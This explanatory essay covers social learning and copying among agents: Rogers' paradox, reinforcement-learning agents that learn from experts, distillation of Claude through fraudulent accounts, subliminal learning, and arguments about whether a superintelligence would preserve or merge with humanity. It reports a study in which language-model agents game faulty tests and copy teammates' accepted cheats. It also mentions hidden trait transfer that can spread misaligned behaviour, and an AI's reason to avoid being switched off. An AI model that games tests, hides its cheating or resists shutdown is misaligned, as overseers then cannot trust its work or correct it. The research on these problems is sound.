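One reader of *Diagonalization* objected that erratic behaviour makes things worse for an agent whose adversary can fully predict it, because the erratic act may be what the adversary wanted. The reader suggested sticking to a fixed procedure and avoiding unusual actions instead. Hackers and people who trick language models into breaking their rules often succeed by creating a situation the designers never considered, so an agent with fewer possible actions gives them less to exploit. Habryka agreed that randomising to protect against the worst case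 is different from acting erratically. But sticking to a procedure is safe only if the procedure has no flaw. KataGo, for example, kept playing in its usual way while attackers surrounded its stones.

Habryka acknowledges that the model leaves out allies, such as an independent auditor who could check what the adversary says. The model also assumes a conflict, but an agent that treats a stranger as an enemy may cause one, much as Anthropic's agents did when they mistook conflicting instructions for sabotage.

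Another reader argued that agents can often reason about each other without either being "bigger", and that an agent can benefit from being predictable. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. If the predictor is much simpler than the agent, the agent wins the large prize only by keeping its reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow.

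## When does an agent gain by learning from or copying another?

An agent that can't predict another may still benefit from copying what the other does. A club chess player can read a grandmaster's opening moves in the newspaper and play them without knowing why they are good. But if an opponent replies differently from the grandmaster's opponent, the player has nothing to copy.

Social learning means learning from other agents or copying them, as opposed to learning individually by trial and error. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) reports simulations in which agents gained from observing an expert even though they never tried to work out the expert's reasons.

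### When copying pays

Copying may work best when the agent can see who is doing well. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* reports a quiz experiment in which 225 people could copy each other's answers. When participants could see how successful or popular the others were, those who copied more scored higher. Without this information, the evidence for a benefit was weaker. The two estimates overlap a good deal, so the experiment only hints that this information increases the benefit of copying.

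An agent gains by copying another only if their goals and situations are similar, or if it knows how they differ. In matching pennies, Even wins when the two coins match and Odd wins when they differ. Even may do well by always showing heads, but Odd would lose every round by copying it. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* describes an experiment in which people watched others choose. Participants playing the same game as the people they watched would do best to copy the majority, while those whose game had a different best option would do best to copy the minority.

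Finally, copying has to be safer or easier than finding out alone. A rat that eats only what its elders eat is less likely to be poisoned than one that tries every new food, but it misses any good food its elders never tried.

### Rogers' model

Copying that takes little effort can spread through a population without making it any more successful. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) with an imaginary animal called the snerdwump. Its world has two possible states, each with a different right behaviour. Suppose the right behaviour earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1, so that a guess averages 0. Each generation has a 10 per cent chance of an upheaval, after which the two states are equally likely.

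Some snerdwumps learn alone. They always find the right behaviour, which earns 1 point, but they lose 0.3 points to the effort, so they average 0.7. The others copy a random member of the previous generation and lose no points by doing so. The behaviour they copy was originally found by a snerdwump that learned alone. It earns 1 point if there has been no upheaval since then, and 0 on average if there has.

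If nearly everyone learns alone, a copier's information is one generation old and still good with probability 0.9. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If a share *p* of the population copies, the information is one generation old with probability 1 − *p*, two generations old with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and so on. Multiplying each of these by the chance that no upheaval has happened in that time, and adding up the results, gives

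copiers' average = 0.9(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − 0.9*p*)

| Share who copy | Copiers' average | Average of those who learn alone |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Animals that earn more leave more offspring, so copying spreads as long as copiers do better. It stops spreading when 74 per cent copy and 26 per cent learn alone. Everyone then averages 0.7 points, the same as if nobody copied. This result is famous as Rogers' paradox, although Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, remark that it is odd only because it goes against many researchers' intuitions.

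Making copying easier or harder changes how many agents copy, but not the average payoff. If copying loses a tenth of its benefit, 39 per cent of agents learn alone instead of 26, but the average is still 0.7. The average rises only if individual learning loses less of its benefit.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether an AI system that learns from everybody would raise people's average success. In their simulation, people could learn alone, copy a random person or copy the AI system without effort. The system's chance of being right matched the population's average in the previous round. Average success did not rise, even when copying the AI system took less effort or was more reliable than copying other people. The simulated system only passed on what people already knew, so the result doesn't cover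 AI systems that make discoveries, as Claude Fable did in its work on the Jacobian conjecture.

### Copying selectively

In Rogers' model, each animal either always copies or always learns alone. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a strategy of copying first and learning alone only if the copied behaviour fails. *Model 18*, an online tutorial, works through a version in which every change makes all the old behaviour wrong. With the numbers used above, once everyone follows this strategy, copying works 90 per cent of the time and earns 1 point. In the other 10 per cent, finding the right behaviour alone uses up 0.3 points, which leaves 0.7. The average is 0.97 points instead of 0.7.

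This assumes that the learner can check whether a copied behaviour works without losing any points. If each check took away 0.27 points, the advantage would disappear. Selective copying is therefore most useful for things that are easy to check, like the Jacobian counterexample, and less useful for behaviour whose faults take years to appear.

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) compared many more strategies through a computer tournament like Axelrod's, which offered a first prize of €10,000 and drew 104 entries. The simulated agents had 100 possible behaviours, most with low payoffs, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent could try out an unknown behaviour, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Agents earned points only by using a behaviour. Those that earned more had more offspring, which usually inherited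 their strategy.

The winning entry, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing others, even though trying something new took no longer. When the organisers changed it so that it learned only by trying things out, it came last among the ten finalists.

Copying did so well because agents normally used the best behaviour they knew, so a copier saw behaviour that had already beaten some alternatives. With the tournament's spread of payoffs, if a random behaviour is worth 10 points on average, the better of two averages 15 and the best of three about 18. Copying did poorly in further simulations where copiers could not benefit from this filtering. In the tournament's first stage, copying was worthwhile even though 53 per cent of observations added nothing to an agent's list of behaviours, mostly because the agent already knew what it saw.

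The top two strategies also discounted old information. Suppose the average behaviour earns 10 points, each payoff has a 10 per cent chance of changing in any round, and an agent learned five rounds ago that one behaviour earned 30 points. The probability that this payoff is unchanged is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the agent should expect 0.59 × 30 + 0.41 × 10, or about 22 points.

The tournament doesn't entirely resolve Rogers' problem. Among the finalists, the strategies that ranked highest tended to earn less when a whole population used them. They won by relying on the discoveries of agents that explored more, so a population could end up worse off once they took over.

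### Artificial agents that learn from experts

Ndousse and colleagues brought social learning to reinforcement learning in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agents shared a simple grid world with experts and trained on an extra prediction task that helped them make use of the experts' behavior. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues point out that such agents could not remember what an expert had shown them after the expert left.

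Bhoopchand and colleagues built a three-dimensional world in which an agent has to visit several spheres in an unknown order. The agent gains a point for each correct sphere and loses a point for each wrong one. With four spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in three. A scripted expert, which knows the order, is present for parts of the training episodes and absent for others.

The researchers measured how much the agent learned from the expert by comparing its scores in three conditions:

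transmission = ½ × (score with the expert throughout − score alone) ÷ expert's score + ½ × (score with the expert for the first half − score alone) ÷ expert's score

An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0 on this measure. One that only follows the expert scores about 0.75, because it is lost in the second half, after the expert has left. One that remembers the order scores about 1.

During training, the measure rose to 0.75 and then close to 1, before falling back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order of the spheres by experimenting within a single episode, so the expert no longer made a difference. It became more efficient than the expert, which always went through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge was enough. An agent trained without an expert never reached this stage, because it lost so many points on wrong guesses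 that it learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

Seeing an expert did not help agents in a more complicated world. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, put new agents next to experts in a game like Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools. Agents that could see an expert completed an average of 14.4 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with 15.4 for agents that could not. Agents that could see an expert and were also given Ndousse and colleagues' extra task completed 15.4. However, the experts averaged only 15.8, so the new agents had little to learn from them.

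The agents in this game did help each other in a different way, by building crafting tables that others could use. When four agents learned together, more than 90 per cent of the time an agent used a table, another agent had built it, compared with about 75 per cent if they had picked tables at random. Using another agent's table saves the work of making one and doesn't require predicting or imitating its builder.

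The learner's abilities may matter too. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* found in simulations that natural selection favoured social learning most in agents of middling capacity, and sometimes worked against it.

### Distillation

Developers can copy abilities from one language model to another by distillation, which means training the second model on the first one's outputs. They send a large number of prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and record its replies. They then adjust the weights of the other model, the student, to make those replies more probable. They can do this without having the teacher's weights or knowing how it arrived at its answers.

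AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a rival's model is tempting for the same reason that copying is in Rogers' model, because the rival has already paid for the discoveries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service.

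| Laboratory | Exchanges | What they were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A student model trained on such replies can imitate the steps as well as the result. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Like the copiers in the tournament, a laboratory that distils needs up-to-date information and depends on someone else to produce it.

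Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, says it identified the three laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. TechInformed noted that none of the three had responded publicly when its report appeared, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic also argues that the laboratories' rapid progress depends significantly on what they took from American models, but it gives no measurements of how much their models improved.

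Anthropic warns that a model distilled in this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed badly formatted replies, so that only numbers were left, and trained a student on 10,000 of the lists. For several animals, the student became more likely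 to name the teacher's favourite as its own.

The effect was larger with politicians. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen named him in about 78 per cent of its replies, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. Reading the data would probably not have revealed the problem. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing an animal-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

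*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises an explanation by Schrodi and colleagues. Teachers with different preferences would continue a list in the same way at most points, but differently at a few. When the researchers left these few points out of training, most of the effect disappeared.

The teacher and the student also have to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a preference for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. Qwen named cats 2.0 per cent of the time before training on numbers generated by an OLMo model that preferred cats, and 1.2 per cent afterwards. A company that distils its own model is therefore more exposed to this hazard than one that distils a rival's unrelated model.

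Even when the teacher and student share a base model, the effect is inconsistent. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in the model Ministral, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of replies when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, and in 13 per cent when the test left them out.

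Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and reported that it could spread misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences. OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Nief and colleagues' explanation applies to those results.

### How a cheat spreads

Agents can also copy bad behaviour from each other while they work, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer. Vaid told them not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer for it.

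When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw cheating code labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The agents produced these first cheats themselves, so part of the difference could have arisen because some problems were easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with planted cheats, in which a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent. The rate probably started as high as 44 per cent because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In single-agent runs, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given that sentence alone, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty record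 and no such sentence.

The effect of seeing one accepted cheat varied widely between models. It raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't show that one company's models are generally more resistant.

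The usual conditions for worthwhile copying were present: the teammate's success was visible, the task was the same, and copying took little effort. But the label showed only that the code had passed a faulty test, and because no correct solution could pass it, the code labelled successful was cheating. In Rendell and colleagues' tournament, by contrast, agents filtered behaviour by the rewards it actually brought, which made it worth copying.

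Vaid considers whether the label acts as permission or the cheat simply shows agents a method that works. Both seem to play a part. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so permission matters, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

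The habit sometimes carried over to new work. When agents were given a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. When nobody gave a warning, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

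Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12 per cent. They worked much less well once a cheat had official approval. In small teams, 20 per cent of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the other agents before then.

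## Would an advanced AI have reason to preserve, absorb or merge with other minds?

An agent that learns from another has a reason to keep it around while it has more to learn. But it could have other uses for another mind. Suppose a large clockmaking company discovers a small workshop with unusual skills. It could leave the workshop alone and study each new design, or copy the drawings and close the place down. It could buy the building just for the land. Or the owners could merge the two businesses and agree on how to run the combined company.

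An AI might keep another mind as a source of information, extract its knowledge and then discard the mind, take over its resources, or agree to merge goals with it. A reason to do one of these is not necessarily a reason to do another. For example, a distilled copy of a model keeps working if someone deletes the original, so an AI that wants a model's knowledge may not need to preserve the model.

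### The argument for preservation

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay that its author labels speculative, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would spare humanity out of self-interest. The argument has six steps:

1. Greater intelligence helps an agent reach almost any goal, so almost any superintelligence will try to increase its own.
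2. Intelligence is the ability to compress the world, which means finding patterns that allow a short description to replace a large amount of data.
3. To get better at this, the agent needs complexity that it has not yet compressed. Simulations are "sterile" because they only unfold patterns the agent already has.
4. Complexity outside simulations is rare. Space is mostly empty, stars are simple, and life on Earth, including human civilisation, is the richest deposit anyone knows of.
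5. Destroying humanity would therefore destroy valuable training data.
6. Interference would spoil the data, so the superintelligence does best to watch and leave people alone.

The essay applies this to an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It might one day meet a rival that wants only to make screwdrivers, and something it had learned from people might help it win. The essay predicts that the AI would secure its own survival first, then spread through space while quietly studying Earth. Its evidence is that people protect isolated islanders from contact and sterilise Mars probes. But people may protect the islanders partly because they care about them, which an AI might not.

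### Does an AI need to be curious?

People often investigate things because they enjoy finding out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI could investigate without enjoying it, by calculating how much a piece of information would improve its decisions.

Suppose an agent can dig at one site that is sure to yield 10 points, or at another that is equally likely to yield 30 or nothing. Without more information, it should choose the uncertain site, which averages 15. If a survey could reveal what is there, the agent would get 30 half the time and take the sure 10 otherwise, for an average of 20. The survey is therefore worth up to 5 points to the agent even if it has no curiosity, but the agent has no further use for the surveyor once it has the result.

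Some discoveries are useful in ways nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could still allow for them by learning from past cases how often investigating something odd proves useful, and setting aside some effort to do it. They don't rule out an AI with exploratory urges, but expect these to differ from human curiosity. They also imagine an AI that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying recipes, then make the best one everywhere else until the end of time, because it would explore only while it expected to find something better.

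This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every intelligent mind must find people fascinating. It is a weaker objection to the preservation essay, which assumes only that information is useful. An AI without feelings would still preserve humanity if it expected to learn enough from us.

### Schmidhuber's compression drive

Designers could also try to build curiosity in. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that an agent finds data interesting while it is learning to compress them better. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. The reward is the number of bits the agent saves by improving its way of describing what it has observed:

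reward = bits needed with the old method − bits needed with the new method

Suppose a recording of a song takes up a million bits. If the agent notices that the chorus repeats and uses this to store the song in 700,000 bits, it gets a reward of 300,000, the number of bits saved. It gets no reward for sitting in a dark room, where there is nothing left to compress, or for watching television static, which has no pattern to find.

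Schmidhuber sees both science and art as ways to make this kind of progress. A reporter for the magazine The New Atlantis (2009), who covered his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, doubted that compression explains art. The reporter pointed out that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting itself, not a short equation that might lie behind it.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection after the talk and retells it in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 lecture. An agent with this reward could build a machine that encrypts a simple message and later reveals the key. Suppose the machine turns a 128-bit key into a million random-looking bits. Before the agent sees the key, it has to store nearly all of them. Afterwards it can store just the key and a short program, so it earns a reward of almost a million, and it can do this again and again with new keys. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*,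 Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such machines would supply far more reward than living people could. They suspect that Schmidhuber considered how people could help the AI but never looked for something that would help it more.

The objection applies to only some versions of the drive. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks credits a similar objection to Steve Rayhawk and works out when it holds. If the agent counts only the length of a description, it can store the start of the sequence with a program that tries every key until one fits. That description is about as short as one containing the key, so the agent gains nothing when the machine reveals the key. If the agent also counts running time, but only its logarithm, the key in the example saves about 7 bits.

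But trying every 128-bit key is far beyond any real computer, and Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited computing power, so the objection still applies to them. Looks suggests giving more weight to progress on some data, such as books and human faces, and none to progress on the machine's own output. An AI rewarded this way would have more reason to study people, but only because its designers had built an interest in people into the reward.

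Schmidhuber's later remarks also give people less reason to expect protection. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he expects some AIs to remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", and most to look for opportunities in space. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a BCG interview, he predicts that superintelligent AIs will be interested mainly in each other.

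### Keeping the information without the people

An AI that valued information about humanity might not need living humans. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could preserve our brains, or record how our atoms were arranged and occasionally run a digital copy of someone, or even sell the records to aliens. They think a superintelligence would most likely simply kill us, but use these cases to show that an AI interested in our history would not necessarily keep us alive and well.

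A record cannot show what people would have invented next, and by the preservation essay's reasoning, the digital copies would probably be sterile simulations. But simulation can teach an agent something new unless the agent already sees every consequence of what it knows. KataGo became superhuman at Go mainly by playing itself, under rules it already had. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed from definitions that mathematicians had known for decades, yet none of them had known of it. A weaker version of the premise is more plausible, because an outside source can reveal things that simulation misses, as the ring attack did for KataGo.

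A reader of the preservation essay asked why free and happy people should be the best source of new patterns. The reader suggested that a superintelligence might learn more by making people work in "creativity salt mines", engineering a more obedient species, or building a chaotic machine. The reply was that interference would contaminate the data, much as text written by one language model contaminates the training data of another.

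This reply works if the AI wants to know how people behave when nobody disturbs them. If it wants to know how they would respond to something new, watching them is often not enough, just as it was not enough to distinguish Coop from Grim. An AI could leave one group of people alone for comparison and experiment on the rest.

### Which premises carry the weight?

Few would dispute that information is useful, but the argument depends much more on the claim that free, living people would be worth more to the AI than any other use of the same resources. The essay gives no estimate of this. In the essay, even a small chance of finding a useful pattern is a reason to preserve us, but the AI would also have to consider what it gave up by doing so. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a discovery worth 100 points would make humanity worth 0.1 points as a source of information, so the AI would gain by replacing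 us with anything worth more.

The first step of the argument also supports the conclusion that an AI would have reason to take our resources. Yudkowsky points out in a lecture that an AI would seek resources whether it wanted paperclips or diamonds, just as a traveller takes a taxi to the airport whether the flight is to Toronto or Tokyo. The AI wouldn't need to dislike people or want their knowledge.

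On the other hand, leaving people alone might use very few of an AI's resources. Schmidhuber notes that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that could collect the rest would have reason to preserve humanity if the information it gained from people were worth more than a tiny addition to its other activities, even if better sources existed elsewhere. This is the strongest case for preservation, but it applies only after the AI has expanded into space. An AI still confined to Earth would give up much more by leaving people alone, and they might still be able to switch it off or build a rival. The essay accepts that survival would come first.

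Yudkowsky and Soares don't calculate the amounts either. They argue that matter can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and that people are very unlikely to be the arrangement that suits an AI best. For the early period, when the AI would have to choose between people and other uses of the same matter, this seems more convincing than the case for preservation. Even if an AI did keep people to study them, that alone would give it no reason to keep them happy or free.

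### A value handshake

Whether two minds merge by agreement depends on what each could gain by fighting, not on whether either finds the other interesting. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *values handshakes*, the writer Scott Alexander imagines an AI from Earth that wants paperclips meeting one from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the first would win a war with probability 0.6, they could replace themselves with one AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. They would avoid the losses of a war, including the risk that the winner ends up too weak to resist a third party.

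A merger can also be better than dividing the territory. Suppose one planet has material for 10 paperclips or 2 thumbtacks, and another has material for 2 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each planet, one makes 6 paperclips and the other makes 6 thumbtacks. A merged AI can make 10 of each. Two separate AIs could reach the same result by trading, but they would have to arrange and protect the trade.

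The 60–40 mix is harder to specify than it sounds. The economist John Harsanyi's solution is to give the merged agent a weighted sum of the two parties' utilities:

merged utility = *w* × utility of A + (1 − *w*) × utility of B

Suppose every piece of metal can become one paperclip or one thumbtack, each object is worth 1 to the AI that wants it, and *w* is 0.6. A paperclip then always adds more to the weighted sum than a thumbtack, so the merged AI makes only paperclips. One remedy is to make each additional object count for less than the one before. If both utilities grow with the logarithm of the number of objects, the same weights give a 60–40 split. Another remedy is to draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance of making only paperclips.

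### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's formula also assumes that the parties agree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what goes wrong when they don't. Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red to the robot's camera and a 10 per cent chance of looking green. Bob thinks the reverse.

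They could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives each of them 20. But both would rather have it give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from that plan. The agreement is in effect a bet, and no robot with fixed weights would carry it out. Such a robot always gives Bob the cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and always gives Alice the cake if her weight is above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, two choices tie, but either Alice or Bob still expects less than 27 however the robot breaks the tie.

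Critch proves that the weights must shift if the policy is to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Each party judges the policy by its own beliefs. The robot multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to the robot's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1, so Alice gets the cake.

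The arithmetic resembles Bayes' rule, but it changes whose interests count as well as whose beliefs the robot relies on. After five such observations, all red, the ratio would be 59,049 to 1. If both parties have the same beliefs, they always give the same probabilities, so the weights never change and Harsanyi's formula is correct. A follow-up paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), gives the same result.

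A policy can be Pareto-optimal in this sense and still turn out badly:

| | Split the cake | Decide by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Alice expects | 20 | 27 |
| Bob expects | 20 | 27 |
| Average for each if red and green are equally likely | 20 | 15 |

Deciding by colour produces 30 points in total and splitting the cake produces 40, whatever colour the cake looks. Alice and Bob both favour the bet only because at least one of them is wrong.

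Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she might benefit from learning it before betting, and could offer him more weight in exchange. A mind with useful knowledge could therefore gain some influence over a merged agent by sharing what it knows. But each party also has a reason to misstate its beliefs or exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, and Critch leaves that problem open.

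### How misprediction turns a merger into a fight

Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth 1. Both know that A would win a conflict with probability 0.6, and that the conflict would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Both therefore do at least as well by agreeing to give A any share between 0.48 and 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, including the 0.6 that Alexander proposes.

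Now suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, and B believes it would win with probability 0.7. Fighting would shrink the resources to 0.8, so A expects 0.64 from a conflict and B expects 0.56. They demand 1.2 in total, so no division satisfies both, and they fight.

Two agents don't need perfect forecasts to avoid fighting. If fighting would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, a deal is possible as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.25. If A says 0.65 and B says 0.5, together they demand only 92 per cent of the resources. A more destructive conflict leaves more room for error. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.7 would allow a deal if fighting destroyed at least a third of the resources.

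A and B could also bet, as Alice and Bob did. If both trusted a simulation of the conflict, they could agree to give everything to the side that won it. A would then expect 0.8 and B 0.7, more than either expects from a real conflict. But each would have to reveal its weapons and plans for the simulation to be accurate, and a surprise attack is worth less once the other side knows about it. The loser would also have to hand over its resources, so both would need a commitment they couldn't break.

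Alexander suggests that superintelligences could predict who would win before they fought. Their ability alone doesn't guarantee this, because each would be trying to predict an equally capable opponent that might be hiding something. Wolpert proved that two distinguishable predictors can't both be infallible about each other, but the superintelligences might still agree closely enough about who would win to make a deal.

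A mind too weak to win a fight also gains little from agreement. Suppose B has no chance of winning, but its resistance would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. A would gain by offering B any share below 20 per cent to prevent the conflict. If B could do no damage either, A would gain from a merger only if B had something else to offer, such as information that A could not get by force.
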